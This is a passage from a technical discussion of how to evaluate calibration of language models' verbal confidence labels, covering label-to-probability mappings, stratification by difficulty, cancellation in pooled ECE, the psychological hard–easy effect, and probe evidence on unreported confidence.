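Refitting also reveals little about how useful the labels are. With AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.60, the labels barely separate right answers from wrong ones, so their refitted values must lie close to the overall success rate. For all four models, the refitted labels have lower ECE than the rescaled token probabilities, but also lower AUROC. An evaluator who compared the labels at midpoints with the rescaled token probabilities would find the token probabilities better on both measures, because only the token probabilities had been fitted.

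Refitting with isotonic regression can slightly change the AUROC of the labels by creating ties, although the researchers treat it as unaffected because isotonic regression preserves order. The ties occur when a label has a lower success rate than the less confident label next to it, because the regression then gives both labels the same value.

### A rating scale turned into fractions

When a scale doesn't define a probability for each rating, converting the ratings to probabilities can create apparent underconfidence. *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (Kotaprolu, Maharaj and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on EmoScene, a set of 4,731 short scenarios. For each scenario, the models answered eight yes-or-no questions, each about whether a character feels a particular emotion. In one version of the prompt, they also rated their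 confidence from 1 to 5, and the paper reports these ratings as fractions. Two of the models look strongly underconfident. Llama-3.1-8B had a mean confidence of 0.47, an accuracy of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.40, while Qwen2.5-7B had a mean confidence of 0.43, an accuracy of 0.76 and an ECE of 0.37.

The paper doesn't give the conversion formula. Two simple candidates are r/5, which turns the lowest rating into 0.2, and (r − 1)/4, which turns it into 0. Neither suits a yes-or-no question very well. A model that picks the likelier of two answers has at least an even chance of being right, so its confidence should run from 0.5 to 1, as in 0.5 + (r − 1)/8. The table shows what Llama-3.1-8B's mean confidence would be under each formula, depending on which one produced the published 0.47:

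| Formula behind the published 0.47 | Implied mean rating | With r/5 | With (r − 1)/4 | With 0.5 + (r − 1)/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/5 | 2.35 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| (r − 1)/4 | 2.88 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

With an accuracy of 0.84, the signed gap could range from −0.50 to −0.10, depending on the mapping formula. The model looks underconfident with every formula, but most of the apparent underconfidence disappears with the one that fits the task best.

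The rating instructions raise a more serious doubt, because they define confidence by how clearly the text points to the emotion, while accuracy depends on whether the yes or no is right. A 1 means the scenario has almost no clues about the emotion, and a 5 means the emotion is explicit or the evidence is completely clear. If nothing in a scenario suggests disgust, a model that follows the instructions could rate its confidence at 1 and correctly answer "no". Such cases should be common, because the annotators marked an average of only 1.77 of the eight emotions as present in each scenario, so "no" is the right answer to 78% of the questions.

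Kotaprolu and colleagues infer from the low ratings and high token probabilities that the models' reports don't faithfully reflect their token-level confidence. That conclusion doesn't follow if the ratings measure something else, and changing the mapping wouldn't fix this, because the ratings would still refer to the wrong event. The same doubt applies to the result for Mistral-Nemo, which they call nearly perfectly calibrated at an ECE of 0.09.

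### Should the listener's meaning decide?

One could argue that the only correct mapping gives each label the probability that people take from it, since people are the ones who read the labels. A survey can measure that probability. On this view, GPT-4's ECE on TruthfulQA was 0.241, and the fitted figure of 0.082 relies on label meanings that no reader knows.

This argument is convincing when people see the confidence labels without further explanation. Reporting only the fitted ECE leaves out the error that these readers would make. The 0.235 is a fair score for the model in the worked example if its users are ordinary readers.

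A survey still doesn't supply one correct number, because people read the same phrase differently. Users may also know more about the model than the survey's respondents did. For example, engineers who have worked with the same coding agent for months may have learned that it is right about three times in four when it says "almost certain". For them, the fitted value is closer to how they understand the phrase. If a program reads the label and displays a percentage or sends the task to a reviewer, the label's ordinary meaning doesn't matter.

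The main result for labels shown to people should therefore use the survey mapping, with a range that reflects how much readers differ. Results from the fitted mapping should be scored on new data and reported separately, for anyone who plans to convert the labels before using them.

### A procedure for reporting sensitivity

Before looking at any outcomes, the evaluator should choose the main mapping, write down the reason for it, and choose a few defensible alternatives. If the prompt defined the labels, the main mapping should follow those definitions. If the labels are undefined and people will read them, it should come from a survey. Adding alternatives after seeing the results makes it easy to manipulate the width of the range.

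The next step is to rescore the stored labels under every mapping. Running the model again with new labels is a different experiment, because its answers may change too. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 0.39 to 0.34 when it used its own phrases instead of the survey's.

In the worked example, the labels are assumed to be meant for ordinary readers, and the convention mapping is the main one. One alternative mapping uses the human ratings compiled by Duan and colleagues. Two more use the 25th and 75th percentiles of survey responses for "almost certain" and "likely". That survey didn't include "unsure", so the lower mapping uses 0.42 from the compiled ratings and the upper one keeps 0.50 from the main mapping.

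| Mapping | Almost certain | Likely | Unsure | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end of survey responses | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.170 |
| Compiled human ratings | 0.920 | 0.655 | 0.420 | 0.184 |
| Convention | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.235 |
| Upper end of survey responses | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.254 |

The evaluator would report an ECE of 0.235, with a range of 0.17 to 0.25. Every label is overconfident under all four mappings, so the direction of the error doesn't depend on which mapping is used. The table omits the thirds mapping because it doesn't describe how readers understand these words. If the prompt had presented the labels as three equal steps, the table would include that mapping and the range would start at 0.08.

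A comparison of several models should include each model's ECE under every mapping and whether the models' ranking changes between mappings. If it does, as it did for the models on TruthfulQA, the ECE supports a claim that one model is better calibrated only if the claim names the mapping.

The report should also include measures that need no probabilities for the labels, such as AUROC and resolution. The most useful addition is a table with each label's count, success rate and interval. In the worked example, the interval for "almost certain" ends at about 0.77. A reader who takes the phrase to mean a higher probability than that can conclude that the model was overconfident when using it, whichever mapping the evaluator chose.

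## Splitting the result by difficulty and success rate

Under the convention mapping, the model in the worked example has an overall ECE of 0.235, but its labels are exactly right on the easy half of its tasks and off by an average of 0.47 on the hard half. Evaluators find such differences by dividing the tasks into strata, groups of similar difficulty, and computing the ECE for each. The result depends on how they define difficulty, and some definitions produce errors even when the labels are as good as they could be.

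### Defining difficulty

A measure of task difficulty must not depend on the attempt being scored. Otherwise, luck on that attempt affects how difficult the task appears.

Sometimes the designer of a task can set its difficulty directly. In *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017) gave 410 people anagrams at three controlled levels of difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* sets difficulty in one of its tests through prompt details that the model can see. The designer sets a parameter like this before the attempt, but still has to check that success falls as the parameter rises.

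The anagram experiment also shows that difficulty depends on who attempts the task. Among the fastest third of participants, about half of those who tried the middle level passed it, compared with about one in ten among the slowest third. A "hard" stratum can likewise be manageable for one model and nearly impossible for another, so reports should give the model's success rate alongside the ECE for each stratum.

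Most real tasks have no adjustable parameter. Evaluators can instead measure difficulty by human ratings or by the time a skilled person needs, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* points out that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for models, and vice versa. It raises a similar concern about asking a model to judge difficulty, because that model has its own biases.

Models are also poor at judging which problems are difficult for them. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of problems from a graduate economics exam. Their ratings identified the hardest problems but barely tracked the models' own success rates on the rest.

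The share of other models that solve a task measures how hard it is for models rather than people, and doesn't depend on luck in the scored attempt. However, a question with a wrong answer key looks hard for every model. Such questions collect in the hard stratum, where a model that confidently gives the right answer appears overconfident.

The same model's success rate over repeated runs of the same task is the measure closest to what an evaluator wants. It is also the easiest to misuse, because a success rate from a few runs depends heavily on chance.

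### The worked example by stratum

The table shows the ECE and signed gap for each half of the worked example, followed by the average of the two ECEs and the pooled ECE over all 1,000 tasks.

| Mapping | Easy: ECE | Easy: signed gap | Hard: ECE | Hard: signed gap | Average ECE | Pooled ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | 0 | 0 | 0.470 | +0.470 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| Thirds | 0.147 | −0.147 | 0.283 | +0.270 | 0.215 | 0.082 |
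| Fitted | 0.226 | −0.226 | 0.226 | +0.226 | 0.226 | 0 |

The fitted mapping has a perfect pooled score but is wrong by 0.226 in both halves. Anyone who relied on it would trust the model too little on easy tasks and too much on hard ones.

The pooled ECE ranges from 0 to 0.235 across the three mappings, but the average over the two halves ranges only from 0.215 to 0.235. Changing the mapping mostly moves error from one half to the other. Even the best possible mapping would leave an average of 0.18. It would assign each label its success rate in the half where the model used it more, which is 0.95 for "almost certain", 0.30 for "likely" and 0.20 for "unsure".

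### Why the pooled score can't be higher than the average

Pooling strata cancels errors in opposite directions, just as merging labels does. Under the thirds mapping, 333 of the 400 easy tasks labeled "almost certain" should have succeeded, but 380 did, 47 more than expected. Of the 250 hard tasks with the same label, 208 should have succeeded, but 100 did, 108 fewer than expected. Scoring the strata separately gives a total error of 155 tasks, while pooling them leaves only the difference, about 62.

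The general argument is short. Let nₖₛ be the number of times the model uses label k in stratum s, and aₖₛ the label's success rate there. The label's total error is the sum of its errors in the strata:

nₖ(aₖ − cₖ) = Σₛ nₖₛ(aₖₛ − cₖ).

The absolute value of a sum can't exceed the sum of the absolute values. Adding up the labels and dividing by N therefore gives

ECE ≤ Σₛ (Nₛ/N) ECEₛ,

where Nₛ is the number of tasks in stratum s and ECEₛ is its score. The two sides are equal if no label is overconfident in one stratum and underconfident in another. That is why the convention mapping gives 0.235 both ways. The inequality requires the same mapping and the same bins in every stratum.

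A low pooled ECE is therefore compatible with large errors in every stratum. Calibration within strata is a stricter condition,

Pr(Z = 1 | C = p, S = s) = p, for every p and every stratum s.

Multicalibration is a version of this condition that covers many groups at once. The groups can overlap, as "hard tasks" and "tasks in Python" do. In the worked example, no mapping that gives each label a single value can meet the condition, because each label's success rate differs between easy and hard tasks.

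Splitting also raises the part of the ECE that is due to chance, since each label's success rate now comes from fewer tasks. If the labels were perfectly calibrated in both halves, the chance ECE under the convention mapping would rise from 0.014 to an average of about 0.019 across the halves. This increase is harmless with two strata and three labels, but it grows quickly with more of either. Any simulation of the chance level should use the same strata.

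### A benchmark scored within task categories

Shen, Zong and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of cancellation on MMDM, a benchmark of 5,448 decision questions in 16 categories. They tested models that assign a probability to every option in a single step, without writing out any reasoning. The study uses the probability of a model's top option as its confidence instead of verbal labels, but cancellation works the same way. For 3,537 questions with one right answer, they computed the ECE with ten bins, first on all the questions together and then within each category, and averaged the category results weighted by number of questions.

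| Model | Pooled ECE | ECE within categories |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.054 | 0.106 |
| Intern-Decision | 0.085 | 0.110 |
| OpenJev | 0.092 | 0.116 |

Jev's clear lead on the pooled score almost disappears within categories. Its confidence was 38.6 points too high on emotion recognition and 29.0 points too low on workflow decisions, where the task is to give a valid order of steps. These errors offset each other when the categories were pooled.

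Part of the increase is probably chance. Sixteen categories with ten bins each make 160 groups of about 22 questions on average. If the questions were spread evenly and the success rate were around 0.8, a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.07 by chance. The actual contribution from chance is smaller because predictions cluster in fewer bins, but it could still account for a good share of the increase, and the three category scores are too close together to rank the models. Jev's errors on the two categories are much too large to be chance, since the standard error of a success rate is at most 0.07 even with only 50 questions in a category.

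The results at high confidence are easier to interpret. Shen and colleagues looked at predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9. Jev made 123 of these on questions about how to retrieve information and 50 on emotions in context, with a mean confidence of 0.97 on both. It was right 97.6% of the time on the retrieval questions and 50.0% on the emotion questions. A user who accepted every answer at this confidence would therefore get very different error rates depending on the task.

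Jev's two largest errors also show that success rate alone can be a poor way to group questions. Across the benchmark, Jev correctly answered 67% of questions with a single right answer, but only 52% of workflow questions and 34% of emotion questions. Sorting categories by success rate might therefore put workflow and emotion questions in the same "hard" group, where their opposite errors would cancel again. Jev's confidence on workflow questions is low, probably because they have many options, so the top option can have a modest probability and still be right fairly often.

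### What sorting by success rate creates

Suppose half of a set of tasks have a true success rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.5. A reporter, human or model, can't tell them apart and states 0.7 for every task. The overall success rate is 0.7, so the reporter is perfectly calibrated. An evaluator who splits the tasks by true success rate will find the reporter 0.2 underconfident on the easier half and 0.2 overconfident on the harder half.

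These errors aren't due to chance, and more data won't remove them. But the split uses information that the reporter didn't have. Without knowing which half a task comes from, the reporter can't do better than reporting 0.7 under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

The extreme case is a split by outcome. The success rate is 1 among the successes and 0 among the failures, so a reported confidence of 0.7 looks 0.3 too low in the first group and 0.7 too high in the second. Under this split, anyone who reports a confidence other than 0 or 1 looks miscalibrated, however good their reports are.

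High confidence on failed tasks is therefore not evidence of overconfidence. In the worked example, the model's mean stated confidence under the convention mapping is 0.78 on both the easy and the hard tasks it failed, although its labels are perfectly calibrated on the easy tasks and badly overconfident on the hard ones. Comparing average confidence on successes and failures can show whether a model discriminates between them, but measuring calibration requires looking at both together.

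Sorting by a success rate from a few runs falls between these cases, because it uses a mixture of true difficulty and luck. Suppose every task has a true success rate of 0.5, the model correctly states 0.5 every time, and the evaluator runs each task five times:

| Successes in five runs | Share of tasks | Average success rate in those runs | Apparent signed gap | Signed gap on fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
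| 0 or 1 | 18.75% | 0.17 | +0.33 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 | 62.5% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 or 5 | 18.75% | 0.83 | −0.33 | 0 |

About 19% of the tasks have at most one success, and on these a correct report of 0.5 looks 0.33 too high. Another 19% have at least four successes, and on these the same report looks 0.33 too low. The tasks are equally hard, so these apparent errors come entirely from using the same runs to sort and score the tasks.

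The evaluator can remove this error by using one set of runs to assign each task to a stratum and comparing the model's confidence with its success rate on a separate set. In the example, tasks from all three rows succeed half the time in the second set of runs. Using more runs per task also reduces the error. With 20 runs instead of five, fewer than 1% of these tasks would succeed in at most a fifth of their runs.

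Using fresh runs doesn't remove real differences between tasks. In the earlier mixture of tasks with true rates of 0.9 and 0.5, nearly all the tasks with at most one success in five runs come from the harder half. For these tasks, a report of 0.7 looks about 0.53 too high on the runs used for sorting and 0.20 too high on fresh runs. The drop of 0.33 was due to chance in the sorting runs, while the remaining 0.20 reflects a real difference in success rate that the reporter didn't know about.

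Dropping tasks because of their success rate can also mislead, since it changes which tasks the result describes. *Wrong and More Confident* tested how a red herring, a misleading detail added to a problem, affects a model's answers. It reports the effect for all problems, then again without those the model rarely solved even without a red herring. A red herring can do little harm on a problem the model already fails, so the second result covers only problems where it could do more. The paper treats the result for all problems as the main one, on the grounds that failing a hard problem every time is an ordinary outcome. Dropping all tasks with no successes from a calibration study removes the ones where overconfidence can be largest.

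### The dispute over the hard–easy effect in people

Psychologists argued for decades about how much of this pattern in human judgment is real. In the usual experiment, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population, and state their confidence in the choice from 0.5 to 1. In 1977, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident on sets where they got more right. This became known as the hard–easy effect, and later reviews described it as robust.

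Studies that grouped judgments by the true probability tended to find underconfidence, while studies that grouped them by stated confidence tended to find overconfidence. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) showed that random error in the reports could produce both of these seemingly contradictory results, even if the underlying judgments were perfectly calibrated.

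Suppose 100 tasks have a true success rate of 0.8 and another 100 have a rate of 0.6. A judge knows which group each task belongs to but reports the other group's rate a quarter of the time.

| Group of tasks | Mean report | Success rate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| Reported as 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| True rate of 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| True rate of 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.60 | +0.05 |

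For the same 200 reports, the judge looks overconfident at the top of the scale when the evaluator groups them by reported confidence, and underconfident on the easiest tasks when the evaluator groups them by difficulty.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that researchers had taken the hard–easy effect at face value. They described several ways it can arise without any bias in how people think. One is the regression effect that Erev and colleagues studied. Another is that the signed gap is confidence minus accuracy, so comparing the gap with accuracy uses accuracy twice. If a group scores 5 points above its true accuracy by chance, its signed gap falls by 5 points. Four groups with identical true accuracy and confidence will then show a perfect negative correlation between measured accuracy and overconfidence.

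The ends of the scale have a similar effect, because someone who is certain can only err downwards when reporting their confidence, while someone who is guessing can only err upwards. The scale for two-answer questions starts at 0.5, so people who get half of them right can't be underconfident on average. Labels can create the same constraint. The lowest value in the convention mapping is 0.50, so the model in the worked example would have a signed gap of +0.17 on the hard tasks even if it had labeled all of them "unsure".

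Juslin and colleagues also thought the choice of questions mattered, because quiz writers like surprising facts and so include too many questions for which a sensible guess is wrong. To test this, they compared 95 sets of results from questions selected in the usual way with 35 from representative questions, drawn at random from a defined population, such as all German cities above a certain size.

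| Measure | Selected questions | Representative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Signed gap | +0.09 | +0.01 |

People were equally confident on selected and representative questions but less accurate on the selected ones. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky had earlier objected that representative questions were easier, so the hard–easy effect could explain the difference. Juslin and colleagues responded by comparing sets of questions with the same accuracy. At 65% correct, the signed gap was +0.10 for selected questions and +0.05 for representative ones. Selection therefore matters beyond its effect on difficulty, but half of the gap remained with representative questions.

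The same concern applies to benchmarks whose designers kept questions because earlier models got them wrong. A model whose confidence is reasonable for ordinary questions can look overconfident on such a set.

Juslin and colleagues measured the hard–easy effect by the slope of the signed gap against accuracy. A slope of 0 means mean confidence rises as much as accuracy does, and −1 means it doesn't change with accuracy. The slope was −0.72 for selected questions and −0.53 for representative ones. In the representative data from their own laboratory, it was −0.63 before correction and −0.20 after they corrected for the ends of the scale and for accuracy being part of both variables. They said this nearly eliminated the effect. But the 95% interval around the corrected slope was ±0.27, so the data are consistent with no effect and with a slope of almost −0.5.

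Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, showed how little it takes to produce a negative slope. With d for accuracy on a test and f for mean confidence, the covariance between accuracy and the signed gap is

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d).

This is always negative if mean confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. People who enter numbers at random meet that condition, and so do judges who are perfectly calibrated on every question, because luck affects their accuracy on a finite test but not their confidence. In Merkle's model, calibrated judges who make random reporting errors with variance σ² show a hard–easy effect whenever σ² is below the average of t(1 − t), where t is the true probability of a correct answer. That average is 0.167 if t is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. Experimental estimates of σ² are between 0.015 and 0.03.

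Merkle is right that the presence of the effect can't distinguish good judges from bad ones, but its size can still be informative. In Merkle's model, every test draws its questions from the same pool, so the tests differ in accuracy only by chance. In the worked example, the success rates on the easy and hard tasks differ by 0.57, and each has a standard error of about 0.02 or less, so chance would produce a slope very close to zero. The convention mapping gives a slope of −0.82.

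Others objected to explaining overconfidence away. Harvey (1997) argued that some of it remained after researchers had fixed the selection of questions, and that supporters of the regression account were using the word for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists had set out to explain. Gideon Keren also wrote in 1997 that there was enough evidence to reject the claim that overconfidence is entirely a statistical artefact. The argument continued in 2000 with a critique of Erev and colleagues, *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?*

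Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a bias. Juslin and colleagues accept that one form of regression is real, in that it would recur in a new sample. If confidence is only loosely related to accuracy, people will be overconfident on hard topics every time, whether or not their reasoning is flawed. This may be a nuisance for psychologists looking for such a flaw, but a recurring gap, whatever its cause, matters to someone deciding whether to trust an "almost certain" on a hard task. It makes sense to discard only gaps that vanish on fresh runs or come from the limits of the scale.

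### Could the reporter have known?

If a gap between strata persists in fresh runs and the reporter could have known how hard each task was, the gap is a fault in the reports. If the reporter could not have known, as with the one who stated 0.7 for everything, the gap reflects missing information.

Before starting, participants in Lévy-Garboua and colleagues' experiment saw sample anagrams with solutions and learned that the levels would get harder. They then estimated their chance of passing each level, and the software rejected estimates that rose with difficulty. They were still underconfident about the easy level and overconfident about the harder ones. They knew the order of difficulty but adjusted their estimates too little. However, they didn't yet know their own ability at the task. The success rates at the harder levels also come from a selected group, since only participants who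 passed a level and chose to continue attempted the next one.

A language model most clearly has the information to predict difficulty when the prompt contains whatever makes the task hard, such as a tighter tolerance or a larger number of steps. When difficulty comes from human ratings or other models' results, the evaluator can test whether it was predictable by training a simple classifier to predict success from the question alone. If the classifier separates successes from failures on new questions better than the confidence labels do, the question contained information that the labels left out. The internal probe in the audit by Ghosh and colleagues works in a similar way. If the classifier fails, the test is inconclusive, because a better classifier might succeed.

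In the worked example, a model that could only tell easy tasks from hard ones, and stated 0.90 for easy tasks and 0.33 for hard ones, would have a Brier score of 0.156. The three labels do worse, scoring 0.262 under the convention mapping and 0.205 with fitted values. If anything in the tasks showed which half they came from, the model missed information more useful than all the information in its labels.

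In *Wrong and More Confident*, red herrings did the most damage on problems that the models had rated as easy. A model that doesn't detect a red herring has no basis for lowering its confidence, so an evaluator who puts all the problems with red herrings in one stratum will find the model overconfident there. The stratum's score describes the risk correctly, but it isn't evidence that the model detected the red herrings and failed to lower its confidence.

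A user may know something about difficulty that the model doesn't. The engineer with the bug might recognize it as a kind that coding agents usually fail to fix. If her agent performed like the one in the worked example, "almost certain" would correspond to a success rate of about 0.40 for that kind of bug, whether or not the agent could have known it was hard.

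## Why the error grows as success falls

Under the convention mapping, the model in the worked example has an ECE of zero on the easy tasks and 0.470 on the hard ones. Its success rate is 0.57 lower on the hard tasks, but its mean stated confidence is only 0.10 lower. The difference between these two drops accounts for the 0.470 increase in ECE.

### The signed gap sets a minimum for ECE

Merging labels can't raise the ECE, and merging all of them into one bin leaves only the size of the signed gap. In the earlier notation, where wₖ, cₖ and aₖ are a label's share of use, stated confidence and success rate,

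ECE = Σ wₖ |cₖ − aₖ| ≥ |Σ wₖ (cₖ − aₖ)| = |mean stated confidence − success rate|.

ECE is therefore at least as large as the absolute value of the signed gap, and the two are equal when every label errs in the same direction. On the hard tasks, all three labels are overconfident, by 0.55, 0.45 and 0.30, so the ECE and the gap are both 0.470. Under the thirds mapping, "unsure" is slightly underconfident on the hard tasks, so the ECE is 0.283 and the gap is 0.270.

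Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, prove the same inequality for classifiers in a form that shows what happens as success falls. They define o as the mean confidence on wrong answers and u as the mean of 1 − confidence on right answers, and show that

|o × Pr(wrong) − u × Pr(right)| ≤ ECE.

The left side of the inequality is again the size of the signed gap. On the hard tasks, o is 0.78 and u is 0.16, which gives 0.78 × 0.67 − 0.16 × 0.33 = 0.47. As a model fails more often, the first term gets more weight and the second gets less. If the model's confidence on wrong answers stayed at 0.78 while its success rate fell towards zero, its ECE would approach 0.78. The inequality also holds for the root-mean-square version of ECE.

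### How far confidence follows success

A straight line is the simplest description of how confidence responds to success across strata:

mean stated confidence = α + β × success rate.

The slope β is the change in mean confidence for each unit of change in the success rate. In the worked example it is 0.10/0.57, or about 0.18, and α is about 0.74. Subtracting the success rate s from both sides gives

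signed gap = (1 − β)(s\* − s), where s\* = α/(1 − β).

At s\*, the crossing point, mean confidence equals the success rate. Below it, a model with β under 1 is overconfident, and its gap grows by 1 − β for each unit of success it loses. Here s\* is 0.90 and the gap grows by 0.82 per unit:

| Success rate | Mean confidence on the line | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.92 | −0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
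| 0.75 | 0.87 | +0.12 |
| 0.60 | 0.85 | +0.25 |
| 0.33 | 0.80 | +0.47 |
| 0.10 | 0.76 | +0.66 |

Only the rows for 0.90 and 0.33 come from the data. The other rows rest on the assumption that confidence changes at a steady rate. An evaluator would need more strata to check this, because a line fits any two points perfectly.

Merkle's condition for the hard–easy effect amounts to a fitted slope β below 1. With many strata, β = r × (standard deviation of mean confidence)/(standard deviation of success rate), where r is the correlation between mean confidence and success rate. A low β can therefore mean that confidence is only loosely related to success, or that it follows success closely but within a narrow range, and a high correlation rules out only the first possibility.

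The mapping affects the crossing point much more than the slope. In the example, the thirds mapping gives a β of 0.27 and a crossing point of 0.70, while the fitted mapping gives a β of 0.21 and a crossing point of 0.615, the overall success rate. No mapping can raise β very far, because the model uses "almost certain" only 30 percentage points less often on the hard tasks. Even if that label were mapped to 1 and the other two to 0, mean confidence would fall by only 0.30 and β would be 0.53.

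### Good scores near the crossing point

If an evaluator tests the model only on tasks where it succeeds about 90% of the time, the signed gap will be near zero whatever β is. A model that states 0.90 for every task has a β of zero, yet its ECE is zero on the easy tasks, the same as the example model's, and 0.57 on the hard tasks. The low ECE on the easy tasks is therefore no evidence that either model would state lower confidence on tasks it was likely to fail.

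Progress on a benchmark can mislead in the same way. Suppose a new version of the model raises its success rate on a set of tasks from 0.60 to 0.90 and stays on the same line. Its signed gap falls from 0.25 to zero, and its ECE may fall by as much, even though its confidence responds to difficulty no better than before. To estimate β, the evaluator needs tasks with clearly different success rates, sorted without using the scored attempts.

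Underconfidence above the crossing point has the same cause. When success rises from 0.90 to 1.00, mean confidence on the line also rises, but only to 0.92.

The crossing point may depend more on the confidence scale than on judgement. Juslin and colleagues consider people who spread their confidence ratings evenly over a scale from 0.5 to 1, regardless of the questions. Their mean confidence is always 0.75, so they are overconfident when they get less than 75% correct and underconfident when they get more. In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found the crossing point at about that level. A model that picked its labels at random would cross at a success rate of 0.73 under the convention mapping and 0.50 under the thirds mapping.

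### The limit set by the lowest label

Mean confidence can't be lower than the value of the lowest label. If that value is c_min, then

ECE ≥ c_min − s

in any stratum with a success rate s below c_min. Under the convention mapping, whose lowest value is 0.50, this limit accounts for 0.17 of the ECE of 0.470 on the hard tasks. The other 0.30 arises because the model used "almost certain" and "likely" on 80% of the hard tasks.

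A scale that starts at 0.50 does no harm on two-option questions, where guessing is right half the time. But an agent fixing bugs can fail nearly every time, and with these three labels it has no way to report that it will probably fail. Adding "unlikely", which had a median of 20% in the survey of 123 readers, would lower the bottom of the scale to 0.20.

Offering low labels helps only if the model uses them. The ten-label scale in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* starts with "No chance", which has a midpoint of 0.05. But if a model never used a label below "Better than even", its lowest confidence value would be 0.55, and its ECE on tasks with a success rate of 0.33 would be at least 0.22.

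Real models come close to this. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a set of mathematics problems. Each model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses, and most wrong answers also came with high confidence. If that share were the same on problems with a success rate of 0.10, mean confidence would be at least 0.475 and the ECE at least 0.375.

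An evaluator can separate these two limits by reporting the lowest value the prompt allowed, which is set by the test, and how often the model used the low labels in each stratum, which depends on the model.

### Difficulty the model cannot see

The most charitable explanation researchers have proposed for a low β is that the model can't reliably distinguish hard tasks from easy ones. Suppose a model correctly classifies tasks from the worked example as belonging to the easy or hard half three times in four, and its stated confidence matches the success rate within each class it assigns. It states 0.76 for tasks it classifies as easy and 0.47 for tasks it classifies as hard. These reports are perfectly calibrated over all 1,000 tasks, but mean confidence is 0.69 on the easy half and 0.54 on the hard half, so β is only 0.25.

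This model's best report lies between its estimate for the individual task and its overall success rate, so it crosses at the overall rate, 0.615. The model in the example crosses at 0.90 under the convention mapping. Missing information could explain that only if the model's reports were based on an expected success rate of 90%.

Some evidence supports this explanation. In *Wrong and More Confident*, the models' difficulty ratings correlated only weakly with their accuracy (−0.185). They rated problems with a red herring 0.18 points easier on a ten-point scale than the clean versions (p = 0.071), although the red herring lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) sampled three more answers to each of 100 TriviaQA questions. For four of one model's nine errors and two of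 the other's eight, all three samples agreed with the wrong answer, so repeated sampling gave no sign of those errors.

Confidence may also reflect how familiar the wording is rather than how difficult the question is. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared verbal confidence with confidence from token probabilities. On a task built around humorous edits of names, accuracy was fairly low but the two kinds of confidence agreed well. The paper suggests that both may depend on how familiar a name looks, even when the model picks the wrong option.

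The main evidence against this explanation comes from probes. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* found that simple linear probes of open models' internal states outperformed the models' stated confidence in all three subject areas it tested. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict how often Qwen2.5-7B would answer a question correctly over 50 samples. Its output correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rate, though the prompt never mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence, and the directions of the two probes in the model's internal state were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity below 0.04).

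Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information but fails to report it. The claim that this model has the information is well supported. The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they sound, because in a space with thousands of dimensions two probes can point in different directions and still make similar predictions. A probe also learns from thousands of graded answers, which the model may never have been trained to connect with words such as "likely". Still, better training could teach the model to report a signal that the probe can read. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, confidence changed less than the success rate even though the prompt showed how hard each question was.

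### Confidence as a noisy signal

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* attributes the hard–easy effect to noise in the relation between confidence and accuracy, as Erev and colleagues did for people. Noise in a model's reports lowers β only when it pulls them towards the middle of the scale, which happens near the ends of the scale or when the model sometimes picks a label regardless of the task. If the reports were correct on average, random errors would cancel within each stratum and β would be 1.

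The second way would lower β from 1 to 0.18 only if about four labels in five were random. Asking twice about the same answer would then change stated confidence by more than 0.13 on average under the convention mapping. When Meyer and colleagues asked again about fixed answers with equivalent prompts, confidence changed by only 0.043 to 0.084. Their two models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, so the changes could be larger on hard tasks. But Wang and colleagues also found that confidence varied little when they sampled the same question repeatedly, which doesn't look like random choice.

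A model may misjudge a task the same way every time someone asks, so repeating the question can't detect the error. This kind of noise is hard to distinguish from missing information.

### Habits of phrasing

A model may also have learned which confidence expressions usually follow an answer without learning when they are justified. The line for the worked example can be rewritten as

mean stated confidence = (1 − β) × s\* + β × success rate,

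which is what an evaluator would see if the model stated 0.90 out of habit on 82% of tasks and reported its true chance of success on the other 18%. A habit would explain the low slope and the high crossing point together. It also fits the clustering on a few high values that several studies have found.

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, studied how training data influences the confidence a model states. For each answer, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence and the reply. They then estimated which texts had more influence on the stated confidence by comparing gradients, the directions in which training on each text would change the model's parameters.

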